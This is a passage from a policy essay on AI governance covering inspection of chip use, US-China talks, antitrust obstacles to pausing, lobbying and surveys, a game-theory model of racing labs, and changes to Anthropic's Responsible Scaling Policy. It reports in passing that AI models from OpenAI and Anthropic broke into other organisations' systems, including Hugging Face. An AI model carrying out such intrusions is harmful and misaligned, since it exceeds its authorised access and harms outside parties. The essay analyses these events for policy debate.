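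Inspectors can catch a large violation by checking a modest sample of chips. If a company secretly used 10% of its chips for a banned run, the chance that 30 chips picked at random would include none of those chips is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If it used only 1%, the chance rises to 74%, so inspectors would need a bigger sample or repeated visits.

Computing records would not reveal that a small team had discovered a much more efficient way to train models. To address this, MIRI's agreement would ban certain research. Inspectors would have to enforce the ban by interviewing scientists and protecting informers. That would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and even many researchers who want AI to slow down would object to it.

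An agreement between the United States and China would need inspectors whom both governments trust. METR's staff can work inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them, but China is unlikely to accept an American organisation in its data centres, and the United States is unlikely to accept a Chinese one. Joint teams or equipment that both sides had examined might work, but each country would still reveal where its computing power was and how much it had. Truman's and Stalin's negotiators failed to agree on inspections of nuclear plants even after seeing what the atomic bomb could do.

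### The US, China and Britain

The American and Chinese governments have at least started talking. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China called the dialogue just an AI dialogue. Amodei welcomed the channel. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But neither side has to limit anything or let in inspectors.

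At the end of November the British prime minister called for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Hardly any government would publicly oppose that aim, and Britain has had some success with such agreements. In 2023 it persuaded 28 countries, including the United States and China, to sign the Bletchley Declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. The declaration did not limit anyone's models, which probably made it easier to sign. A pact that really kept humans in control would have to specify which models it covered and who could inspect them, and governments are most likely to disagree on those points.

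### Who would gain from a slowdown?

The usual objection is that China would catch up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei said American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the estimate by Gould and Bostock is right, a 60-day wait would cause a total delay of about four months, or one-third to two-thirds of that lead. A six-month pause could use up all of it.

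The Indian Express reports that Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by restricting chips and protecting American models against theft and copying. thezvi considers the American lead large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further alone. That doubt is plausible, because a developer that learns partly by copying the leader will slow down when the leader does. But chip restrictions also make it harder to persuade Beijing to join an agreement, because a government that thinks Washington wants to hold it back will suspect that inspections have the same purpose.

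American competitors could take advantage of a slowdown too. Freedom Bunker relays the complaint that Google isn't slowing down, and notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic waits 60 days and Google doesn't, Anthropic loses 60 days' use of its best model, but neither falls behind the other if both wait. This is why Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for common rules. It is also why a voluntary slowdown probably can't last long unless most frontier developers join.

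AI companies may not be allowed to agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new products could count as one. Making the agreement for safety reasons may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected safety as a reason to avoid competition.

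Alaga and Schuett saw antitrust law as one of the main obstacles to coordinated pausing, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would need the government's help. A law requiring a pause would solve most of the problem, because companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other, and they can generally lobby for a law together. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, perhaps on condition that officials attend the meetings and publish what the companies agree.

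Many people think companies should not set their own pace, even if the law allows it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's article that the largest developers would write the rules and shut everyone else out. He adds that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. The complaint about officials applies less to a waiting period than to a licence. A waiting period ends unless an agency extends it, so an official cannot block a model forever by doing nothing. A law could also let the company challenge each extension in court.

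His complaint about who writes the rules is harder to answer. Congress could set the length of the wait after hearing from people outside the industry, but legislators would still depend on the developers to tell them how fast AI is improving and how much of the work it does. OpenAI has published its perplexity scores, which helps a little because outsiders can now dispute the company's interpretation of them.

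Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them to protect computer systems from other people's AI. If careful developers slow down and criminals get strong models anyway, everyone is less safe. He doesn't think this justifies racing, and a developer can do a lot of defensive work with the models it already has. The argument for training quickly is stronger if a law slows only the companies that would have been careful without it.

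### Those who want more than pacing

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone think that slowing down by a few months is not enough. MIRI would stop the training of larger models altogether until somebody can show that it is safe. In this view, developers following Amodei's plan would reach the same dangerous models slightly later, with safety methods that might still not work. Amodei expects the extra research time to make a much bigger difference. The two sides disagree mostly about how hard the safety problem is, and nobody can prove either side wrong until researchers have a method that works on models smarter than people.

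thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country and company joined. Amodei has given three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. Only the risk from authoritarian states would disappear if China signed a treaty that inspectors could enforce. If the other two reasons are enough for him, then better verification would not change his mind about a pause, though it might persuade him to accept a much slower pace.

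## Why do different groups ask for different rules?

Unlike MIRI and Amodei, most people who argue about AI rules have no firm opinion on how hard it is to make AI safe. Chip sellers, screenwriters and voters in Ohio towns still want different rules, and there are at least four possible reasons. They may fear different harms, bear different burdens, hold different powers, or trust different institutions.

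### Harms, costs, powers and trust

If groups ask for different rules because they fear different harms, each group's rules should address the harm it fears. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misidentified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. When Gebru and her co-authors objected to the 2023 pause letter, they asked for a law that would make developers document and disclose their training data. Unrepresentative data often causes such errors, so this rule addresses the harm, while a rule requiring developers to secure their models' weights would not.

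OpenAI and Anthropic feared much the same thing but backed different negotiations. By September 2026, both had disclosed break-ins by their own models and both wanted pacing. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic doubted them. Democrats and safety groups were also sceptical because they thought the talks might let the industry police itself.

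If costs are the reason, people should resist rules they would pay for and welcome rules that others would pay for. The chip bills fit this explanation, since Nvidia opposes them and two developers that sell no chips support them. But it fits badly with OpenAI employees' objections to funding a push for light federal regulation, since such regulation would presumably have helped their employer. Greg Brockman, the company's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light regulation, and planned to give the same again. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he backed out of the second donation amid massive pushback from staff.

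People are likely to ask for rules that their institutions have the power to make or run. A town cannot test a frontier model, but it can block a data centre. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures on restricting data centres, in ten states, on the ballot in November 2026. Voters sided against the industry in all but one. Similarly, Lau and colleagues relay a report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

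But some people with power decline to use it. House Speaker Mike Johnson could do more than almost anyone to bring an AI bill to a vote, but in September he played down his role and spoke of a "partnership" with AI companies, according to Gold and Wu.

Trust should matter most when people agree about what to do but disagree about who should do it. Like Amodei, Karpf thinks putting outside evaluators inside AI companies is potentially a good idea. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that bank supervisors can do their job only because the government requires banks to admit them. If a company invites evaluators in by choice, he expects them to end up either applying for jobs there or being hopelessly outmatched by its staff.

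But people sometimes support giving power to officials they distrust. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chips. Democrats have also sponsored bills that would let the Commerce Secretary halt an AI model. They may expect someone else to hold the job by the time such a law takes effect, or they may have chosen Commerce because the government's AI testing office is already there.

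These explanations account for different parts of a group's position. As in nuclear physics and biology, the harm people fear best explains which kind of rule they want, while trust and power better explain whom they want to run it. Cost better explains whom they want to exempt. A group's position usually involves all of these, so a single case rarely shows which explanation is right.

### Three theories of how a demand becomes a rule

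Political scientists and economists studied this kind of dispute long before it arose over AI. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued that an issue comes to count as a matter of security when somebody with authority, often in government, declares that a threat endangers the survival of something people value and that ordinary procedures are inadequate. If the audience accepts this, the government can take exceptional measures that people would normally resist. They called this process securitisation. It can happen whether or not the threat is real, and it works more easily when the threat resembles one that people already fear, such as a hostile army. The three scholars generally preferred to keep issues within ordinary politics.

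The June 2026 export ban on Anthropic's strongest models fits this description, since officials cited national security and acted without an AI safety law. But President Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax, even though a takeover would be far worse than the danger his administration did accept, which was foreigners getting hold of a hacking tool. Securitisation theory can explain this difference, because foreign hackers are a more familiar enemy than a runaway AI. The theory is less useful for predicting how officials will respond once they accept a threat, since here they could have chosen secrecy or testing instead of a ban.

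In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked for American regulators, described another way that rules come about. Some places forbid the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists openly support the ban because they object to drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, also like it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists give legislators a respectable reason to pass a law that also makes money for the bootleggers, and the two groups never need to meet for this to happen.

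The fight over selling chips to China looks similar. Legislators who worry about Chinese military power give the public reason for the bills, and American developers stand to gain from them. But unlike a bootlegger, who doesn't want people to drink less, an Anthropic executive may believe the security argument as well as profit from it. So although Yandle's theory explains why the alliance is strong, we can't use it to infer what any member believes.

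The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies Yandle's idea to AI safety rules. It argues that campaigners meet legislators repeatedly and shape how they see a field they barely know. Legislators then focus mostly on harms and controls, and industry lobbyists change the details to suit their companies. The response to Anthropic's draft bill partly contradicts this account. Safety advocates such as Nathan Calvin and Alex Bores were among the bill's sharpest critics, which showed that the supposed Baptists and bootleggers wanted different laws once the details were written down.

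In *An Advocacy Coalition Framework of Policy Change* (1988), the political scientist Paul Sabatier argued that policy in any field comes out of a contest between coalitions of legislators, officials, campaigners, researchers and journalists. Each coalition is held together by shared beliefs, which he sorted by how easily they change. Basic values, such as how much freedom matters compared with safety, hardly ever change. Beliefs about the general direction of policy rarely do, and usually only after a shock from outside. People give up details, such as a reporting deadline, fairly readily when new evidence comes in. He thought one has to watch for a decade or more to see any of this.

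The dispute over how strictly to regulate AI has begun to produce such coalitions. Leading the Future brings together investors and executives who want light federal rules. Its rival, Public First, connects Anthropic's leaders with safety advocates and the legislators who wrote the state AI laws. Brockman, who helped fund Leading the Future, fits less neatly because he also signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence on 30 November. Sabatier would look for a shock to explain this, and the summer's break-ins are an obvious candidate, although they came from Brockman's own company. The coalitions are only about a year old, so it is too early to know whether shared beliefs hold them together or only money and a common opponent.

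### What experts agree on

Surveys can show whether people who disagree in public also disagree when asked the same question. In 2023 Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues sent a survey to 92 experts at AI laboratories, universities and civil-society organisations, and received 51 replies. Their paper, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, listed 50 measures that laboratories might take, and on average the respondents agreed with every one. Ninety-eight per cent wanted laboratories to assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities and admit third-party auditors. Laboratory staff agreed more strongly on average than academics or people in civil society.

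This result counts against the idea that developers and outsiders disagree about safety measures themselves, but the survey has limits. It asked what laboratories should do, but not who should make them do it or how much delay would be worth accepting, the questions that later divided Congress. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and 51 people cannot represent the field.

A newer and much larger survey casts doubt on a simple link between fear and demand for rules. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet similar shares of both groups, 56% of experts and 58% of the public, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little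 than too much. The question did not name particular rules, and the groups might well have disagreed about those.

For *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 experts and found that they fell roughly into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and resources. The least worried experts tended to know the least about such ideas. This could be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read them. Field surveyed everyone only once, so his results can't separate these explanations.

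### Lobbying and public comments

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and resulted from industry influence. Successful lobbying for a good law doesn't meet this definition, nor does a bad law that no company sought.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society. In 15 of the interviews, the expert described agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others. Direct lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. The experts most feared weak regulation or none, whereas David Sacks fears rules that only large companies can afford. Wei and colleagues also cite a count, based on lobbying records, of 120% more lobbyists working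 on AI in 2023 than in 2022, with industry organisations employing 85% of them.

The large number of lobbyists doesn't show what they achieved. The 17 people interviewed were well informed, but they could only report what they believed, and none of them came from the industry. To show capture, a researcher would have to show what the law would have looked like without the lobbying, which is very hard.

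The White House published 10,068 responses to its early 2025 call for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 of them closely and used a language model to sort the rest. Technology companies mostly wanted innovation, American leadership and federal preemption, while civil society wanted accountability and protection from harm. Frontier laboratories and internet platforms tended to argue for speed, while older suppliers of business technology tended to argue for responsible use. Hardly any company put safety first, though Anthropic notably did.

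Anthropic was an exception, which suggests that cost alone doesn't explain the different positions, because it sold much the same product as OpenAI and would have faced similar rules. But the White House had asked for help in removing barriers to American AI leadership, so respondents had a reason to stress what the administration wanted to hear. The categories are also rough, since Carvão and colleagues counted PepsiCo, JPMorgan Chase and all private individuals as civil society. When they used two language models to classify each comment's outlook, the results matched only about 85% of the time.

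One worry about regulatory capture is that companies overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can produce. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined this using 13,698 comments on 40 federal requests for comment related to AI. The study removed very short comments, duplicates and attachments, then extracted the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil-society groups cited more research and more law.

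Companies therefore don't seem to dominate this channel by volume of evidence. They may not need to if they can make their case in private meetings, which leave no citations to count. Public comments may also have little effect on rules. Tran and colleagues mention an earlier study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

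### Voters and campaign money

In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reports. In the same poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, according to *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin. Asked about a new data centre in their own community, 76% opposed it.

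It is hard to tell from this what voters were afraid of. Some news reports describe the NBC question as covering AI as well as data centres, and a voter might oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, water, noise, jobs or fear that AI could end the world. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who thought AI does more harm than good were against having a data centre nearby, while those who thought AI would help society were more open to it. That suggests some of the anger was about AI itself, though people who dislike a nearby data centre may come to dislike AI because of it.

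The polls are weaker still as evidence of what decided the election. A lifelong Democrat can truthfully call data centres crucial even if they would have voted Democratic anyway. The CBS poll found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their area, yet they mostly voted Republican. The Free Press Journal notes that in a Wisconsin poll before the election, voters ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy among their concerns.

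A ban on data centres is also different from a rule about dangerous AI. If one county rejects a developer's site, the developer can build in another county and train the same model there.

The AI industry put campaign money into both sides of the argument over regulation. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules. On the other side, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had personally given Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that none of it went to elections.

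Both networks concentrated their spending on Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge counted $21.3 million spent on the race, about 42% of the two networks' total primary spending. NDTV Profit gives slightly higher figures, with $15 million for Bores and $8 million against him. Bores lost this race, the most expensive one, even though his side spent nearly twice as much, but nobody can say how he would have done without that money.

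Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 (85%) won seats, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without help, so its higher win rate doesn't mean that its money worked better. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance observers told him the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become.

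Money doesn't reliably buy a candidate's opinion either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Those funders may be content with a chance to talk to legislators, since a determined group needs far fewer votes to block a federal law than to pass one.

### AI as a normal technology

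Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that much of the alarm rests on a mistaken picture of how technology changes the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which had far-reaching effects but took decades to have them. Researchers may invent a better method in a few months, but companies then have to turn it into products that work, and people have to reorganise their jobs around them. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially in medicine and other fields where mistakes have serious consequences. That would leave time to notice problems and correct them.

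They also doubt that making models safer is the best defence against misuse. Suppose someone asks a model to write a friendly email inviting a customer to click on a link. The email could be marketing or fraud, and the request doesn't show which. But an email provider can see that the same sender has written to 40,000 strangers and that the link leads to a fake bank. They would therefore put most defences where attacks arrive, such as in email systems.

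They therefore argue for resilience (building a society that can withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them) and against nonproliferation (trying to keep powerful AI in few hands). Licensing and limits on open models would concentrate AI in a few companies, and if one of them failed or had its model stolen, everyone else would be unprepared. They prefer measures that would help whichever view of the future is right, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, better public knowledge of how people use AI, and stronger defences.

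Several of those measures are close to what Anthropic asked for in 2025, although Anthropic was much more worried than they were. People with very different views of the stakes can support the same disclosure law. They disagree about blocking and pacing, whose drawbacks are justified only if a single model might do something irreversible.

The events of 2026 gave both sides some evidence. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage before people stopped it, as one would hope in a resilient society, but OpenAI was slow to notice it, and resilience depends on noticing attacks. The argument from slow adoption also overlooks that criminals can start using a new model the day it appears, even if a hospital needs years to reorganise around AI. Resilience is probably the better long-term answer to cyberattacks, but it is less convincing for an engineered virus, which has no quick fix.

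### People who want present harms dealt with first

Many researchers and campaigners focus on people AI has already harmed. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after a face-recognition program wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to a security video. The program was not a frontier model, so a rule that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would not have protected him.

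When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said it was "written by and for tech billionaires" and neglected people "already being affected by AI" (AI Now Institute's *Trump unveils AI plan that aims to clamp down on regulations*). A coalition of organisations had put out a rival People's AI Action Plan. New America's *OTI Joins Organizations in Signing onto the People's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists its aims as public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future and security for all. Preventing catastrophe could fall under security, the last aim listed.

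Unions often seek rules through contracts because they already have the power to bargain. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and their new agreement says that studios cannot require writers to use AI and must tell them when material the studios give them was AI-generated. A writer who thinks a studio has broken the agreement can file a grievance. The agreement is therefore a safety protocol in the broad sense, with an enforcement procedure that the voluntary White House accord lacks. Unions have had less success with laws. In 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill, backed by the state's labour federation, that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

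Congress now has proposals of both kinds. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a House bill to make data centres pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need, and Senator Mark Warner's proposed fund to retrain workers. It also lists the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from it. Sanders has spent his career on wages and inequality, so the same person can worry about both workers and superintelligence. William Lawrence, a newly elected congressman from Michigan, built his campaign on opposing a local data centre development and also called for a pause on AI.

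Still, some critics think that talk of extinction pushes present harms aside. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this complaint and asked people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the lower its probability must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The principle is sound, but it doesn't show how to divide a limited budget between preventing an unlikely disaster and addressing harms that have already happened, such as a false arrest.

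In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk draw the public's attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated different risks.

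Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, however, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses at once, which makes chance findings more likely. It did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

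Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so their study supports causal claims better than any of the surveys do. But it measures only the effect of five headlines on a person's answers a few minutes later. Years of alarming news might have a different effect. Legislatures might also respond differently because their time and staff are limited. A committee that spends a month on superintelligence cannot spend that month on face recognition, even if its members care about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the findings as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

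### Do developers exaggerate the danger?

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture goes beyond the cost of audits. Some critics believe developers talk up the danger so that officials will write rules that suit the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains how companies could get such rules without any conspiracy. The public gets anxious and asks for action, and legislators, who know they don't understand the technology, ask the companies that do for advice.

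The best evidence comes from cases where a developer asked for different things in public and in private. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to soften parts of the AI Act, arguing in 2022 that its general-purpose models should not automatically count as high-risk. Altman had spent the weeks before the story appeared travelling the world and calling for regulation. The two positions are compatible, because the licences he had proposed that May would also have spared OpenAI's existing products.

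Karpf makes a similar case against Amodei. He thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, and that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

Ojha argues in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei has been consistent, warning about AI and asking for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead, while Anthropic was catching up, and once Anthropic was leading. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks he began warning about AI only when it became profitable to do so. But the rules he wants have changed a great deal, even though his warnings have stayed the same.

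People with nothing to sell have given the same warnings. When the computer scientist Andrew Ng suggested in 2023 that large companies were using fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt open-source competitors, Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat. His example makes it hard to believe that companies invented the fear, though they could still be using it.

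A related accusation is that talk of extinction works as advertising, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues more simply that investment surged because ChatGPT impressed people, and that its success then led to more concern about where AI was heading. It also notes that OpenAI's restrictive agreements with its staff discouraged all criticism. A company that wanted to spread fear of extinction would have had little reason to silence the employees most likely to express it.

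Those who accuse others of regulatory capture have interests too. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies' complaints about capture are sincere, and give the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz as an example. Its co-founder, Marc Andreessen, is a leading backer of Leading the Future.

So both sincere concern and self-interest can lead a company to ask for audits, and the request alone cannot show which is at work. A little arithmetic makes this clearer. Suppose we think it equally likely that a company is frightened or merely calculating, and that either kind would ask for audits nine times out of ten. After the company asks, the chance that it is frightened is:

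0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%

We have learned nothing. Now suppose that 30% of frightened companies would postpone a share sale for the sake of safety, but only 3% of calculating ones would. If the company postpones, the chance that it is frightened rises to:

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 91%

If it goes ahead with the sale, the chance falls only to 42%, because most frightened companies would also have gone ahead. The percentages are invented, but they show why Karpf's point about the share sale counts only slightly against Amodei. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale should count in its favour, though less than the example suggests. OpenAI's agents had just attacked another firm, so it might also have expected a poor price.

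Other actions would be informative in the same way. While Anthropic leads, it could support the same capability ceiling for all developers, which would let its rivals catch up. A developer could ask for weaker rules after reassuring test results, even though strict rules still helped it against competitors. It could also back a strict bill written by someone else instead of circulating its own milder one.

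The most direct way to test whether AI companies exaggerate the danger would be to compare what their executives tell the public with what they tell one another. If a company's private estimates of the danger are as high as its public ones, it isn't exaggerating, even if it also hopes to benefit from the warnings. House Democrats have promised to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and they could use their coming subpoena power to make this comparison.

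## Do developers keep their safety commitments when these become costly?

A company that sacrifices time or money for safety gives better evidence that it is afraid than one that asks for a law. But even a frightened company may refuse to slow down alone, and a hypothetical game shows why.

### A game of two laboratories

Larkspur and a rival called Quill must each decide whether to wait for safety work or race ahead. If both wait, they share the market and earn 2 each (billions of dollars, say). If both race, they still share it and earn 2 each. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing. Racing is also dangerous. Each laboratory that races costs both of them an expected loss of d, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do to each. Larkspur's result comes first in each pair:

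| | Quill waits | Quill races |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur waits | 2, 2 | −d, 4 − d |
| Larkspur races | 4 − d, −d | 2 − 2d, 2 − 2d |

Whatever Quill does, Larkspur gains 2 in business and loses d by racing, so it does better by racing when d is below 2. If Quill waits, Larkspur gets 2 by waiting and 4 − d by racing. If Quill races, Larkspur gets −d by waiting and 2 − 2d by racing.

Quill is in the same position, so for any d between 0 and 2 they both race and get 2 − 2d each, whereas they would get 2 each if both waited. Each therefore prefers a rule that binds them both, which is worth 2d to each. If d is above 2, each waits even without a rule.

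As d rises from 0.1 to 1.9, the value of the rule to each laboratory rises from 0.2 to 3.8, but neither laboratory changes what it does on its own. A developer could therefore become much more frightened, sincerely ask for stricter laws, and still keep racing.

The laboratories may also disagree about the danger. Suppose Larkspur thinks d is 3 and Quill thinks it is 1. Larkspur waits and Quill races alone, expecting to get 3, so Quill would oppose a rule that left it with only 2. The less worried laboratory therefore sets the pace and has less reason to accept a limit.

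In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. They found that more teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Knowing more about one another's abilities can also increase it, because two teams that know they are nearly level can each hope to win by cutting safety a little further.

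Knowing about a rival's precautions, by contrast, may help. Suppose Larkspur and Quill play again with every new model, d is 1, and each waits as long as the other always has. If Quill races, it gains 1 in that round, but both laboratories race from then on and Quill loses 2 in every later round. Quill will therefore wait unless it cares very little about the future. But this works only if Larkspur can tell whether Quill is racing.

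The game also assumes that waiting earns nothing, which Amodei disputes. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If this recruiting advantage were worth 1 to a laboratory that waits, the laboratory would wait once d passed 1 instead of 2. thezvi likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

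### The promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to wait regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic (2023) set out its first Responsible Scaling Policy that September, basing it loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy required stricter precautions for models with more dangerous abilities. Level 1 covered harmless systems such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it trained a level 3 model.

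The company would test a model every three months, and also each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold. Effective computing power counts better training methods as well as more chips. The company aimed to have its tests give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective computing power away from the real danger, so a model just below the warning level could grow fourfold before its next test and still fall short of that danger.

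Anthropic promised to stop training a model if it set off the warning before the next level's precautions were ready. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

Anthropic's policy had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe, but not for ordinary competition. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, since that reasoning could start a race to the bottom.

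Anthropic's board could change its safety policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the company's directors. The 2024 edition added that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 14 May, still promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it no longer required level 3 security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections. The company had kept its promise to strengthen safeguards as its models improved, but it had just made one of those safeguards easier to achieve.

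### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended the company's promise to pause on its own. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company hopes to meet the stricter industry standards but says it cannot commit to following them if others don't.

Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. For now, the term means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

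In both cases waiting would do Anthropic's business little harm, because the rival is either too far behind to take the market or is also being careful. Anthropic no longer promises to wait while a close rival races, which is when keeping such a promise would hurt its business most. Rivals may rarely be far enough behind for the first case to apply, since Amodei says that leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. The policy does not define how large a "significant lead" is.

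Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused alone, it said, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. By its own account, this situation had not yet arisen, so the company withdrew the promise before competition had tested it.

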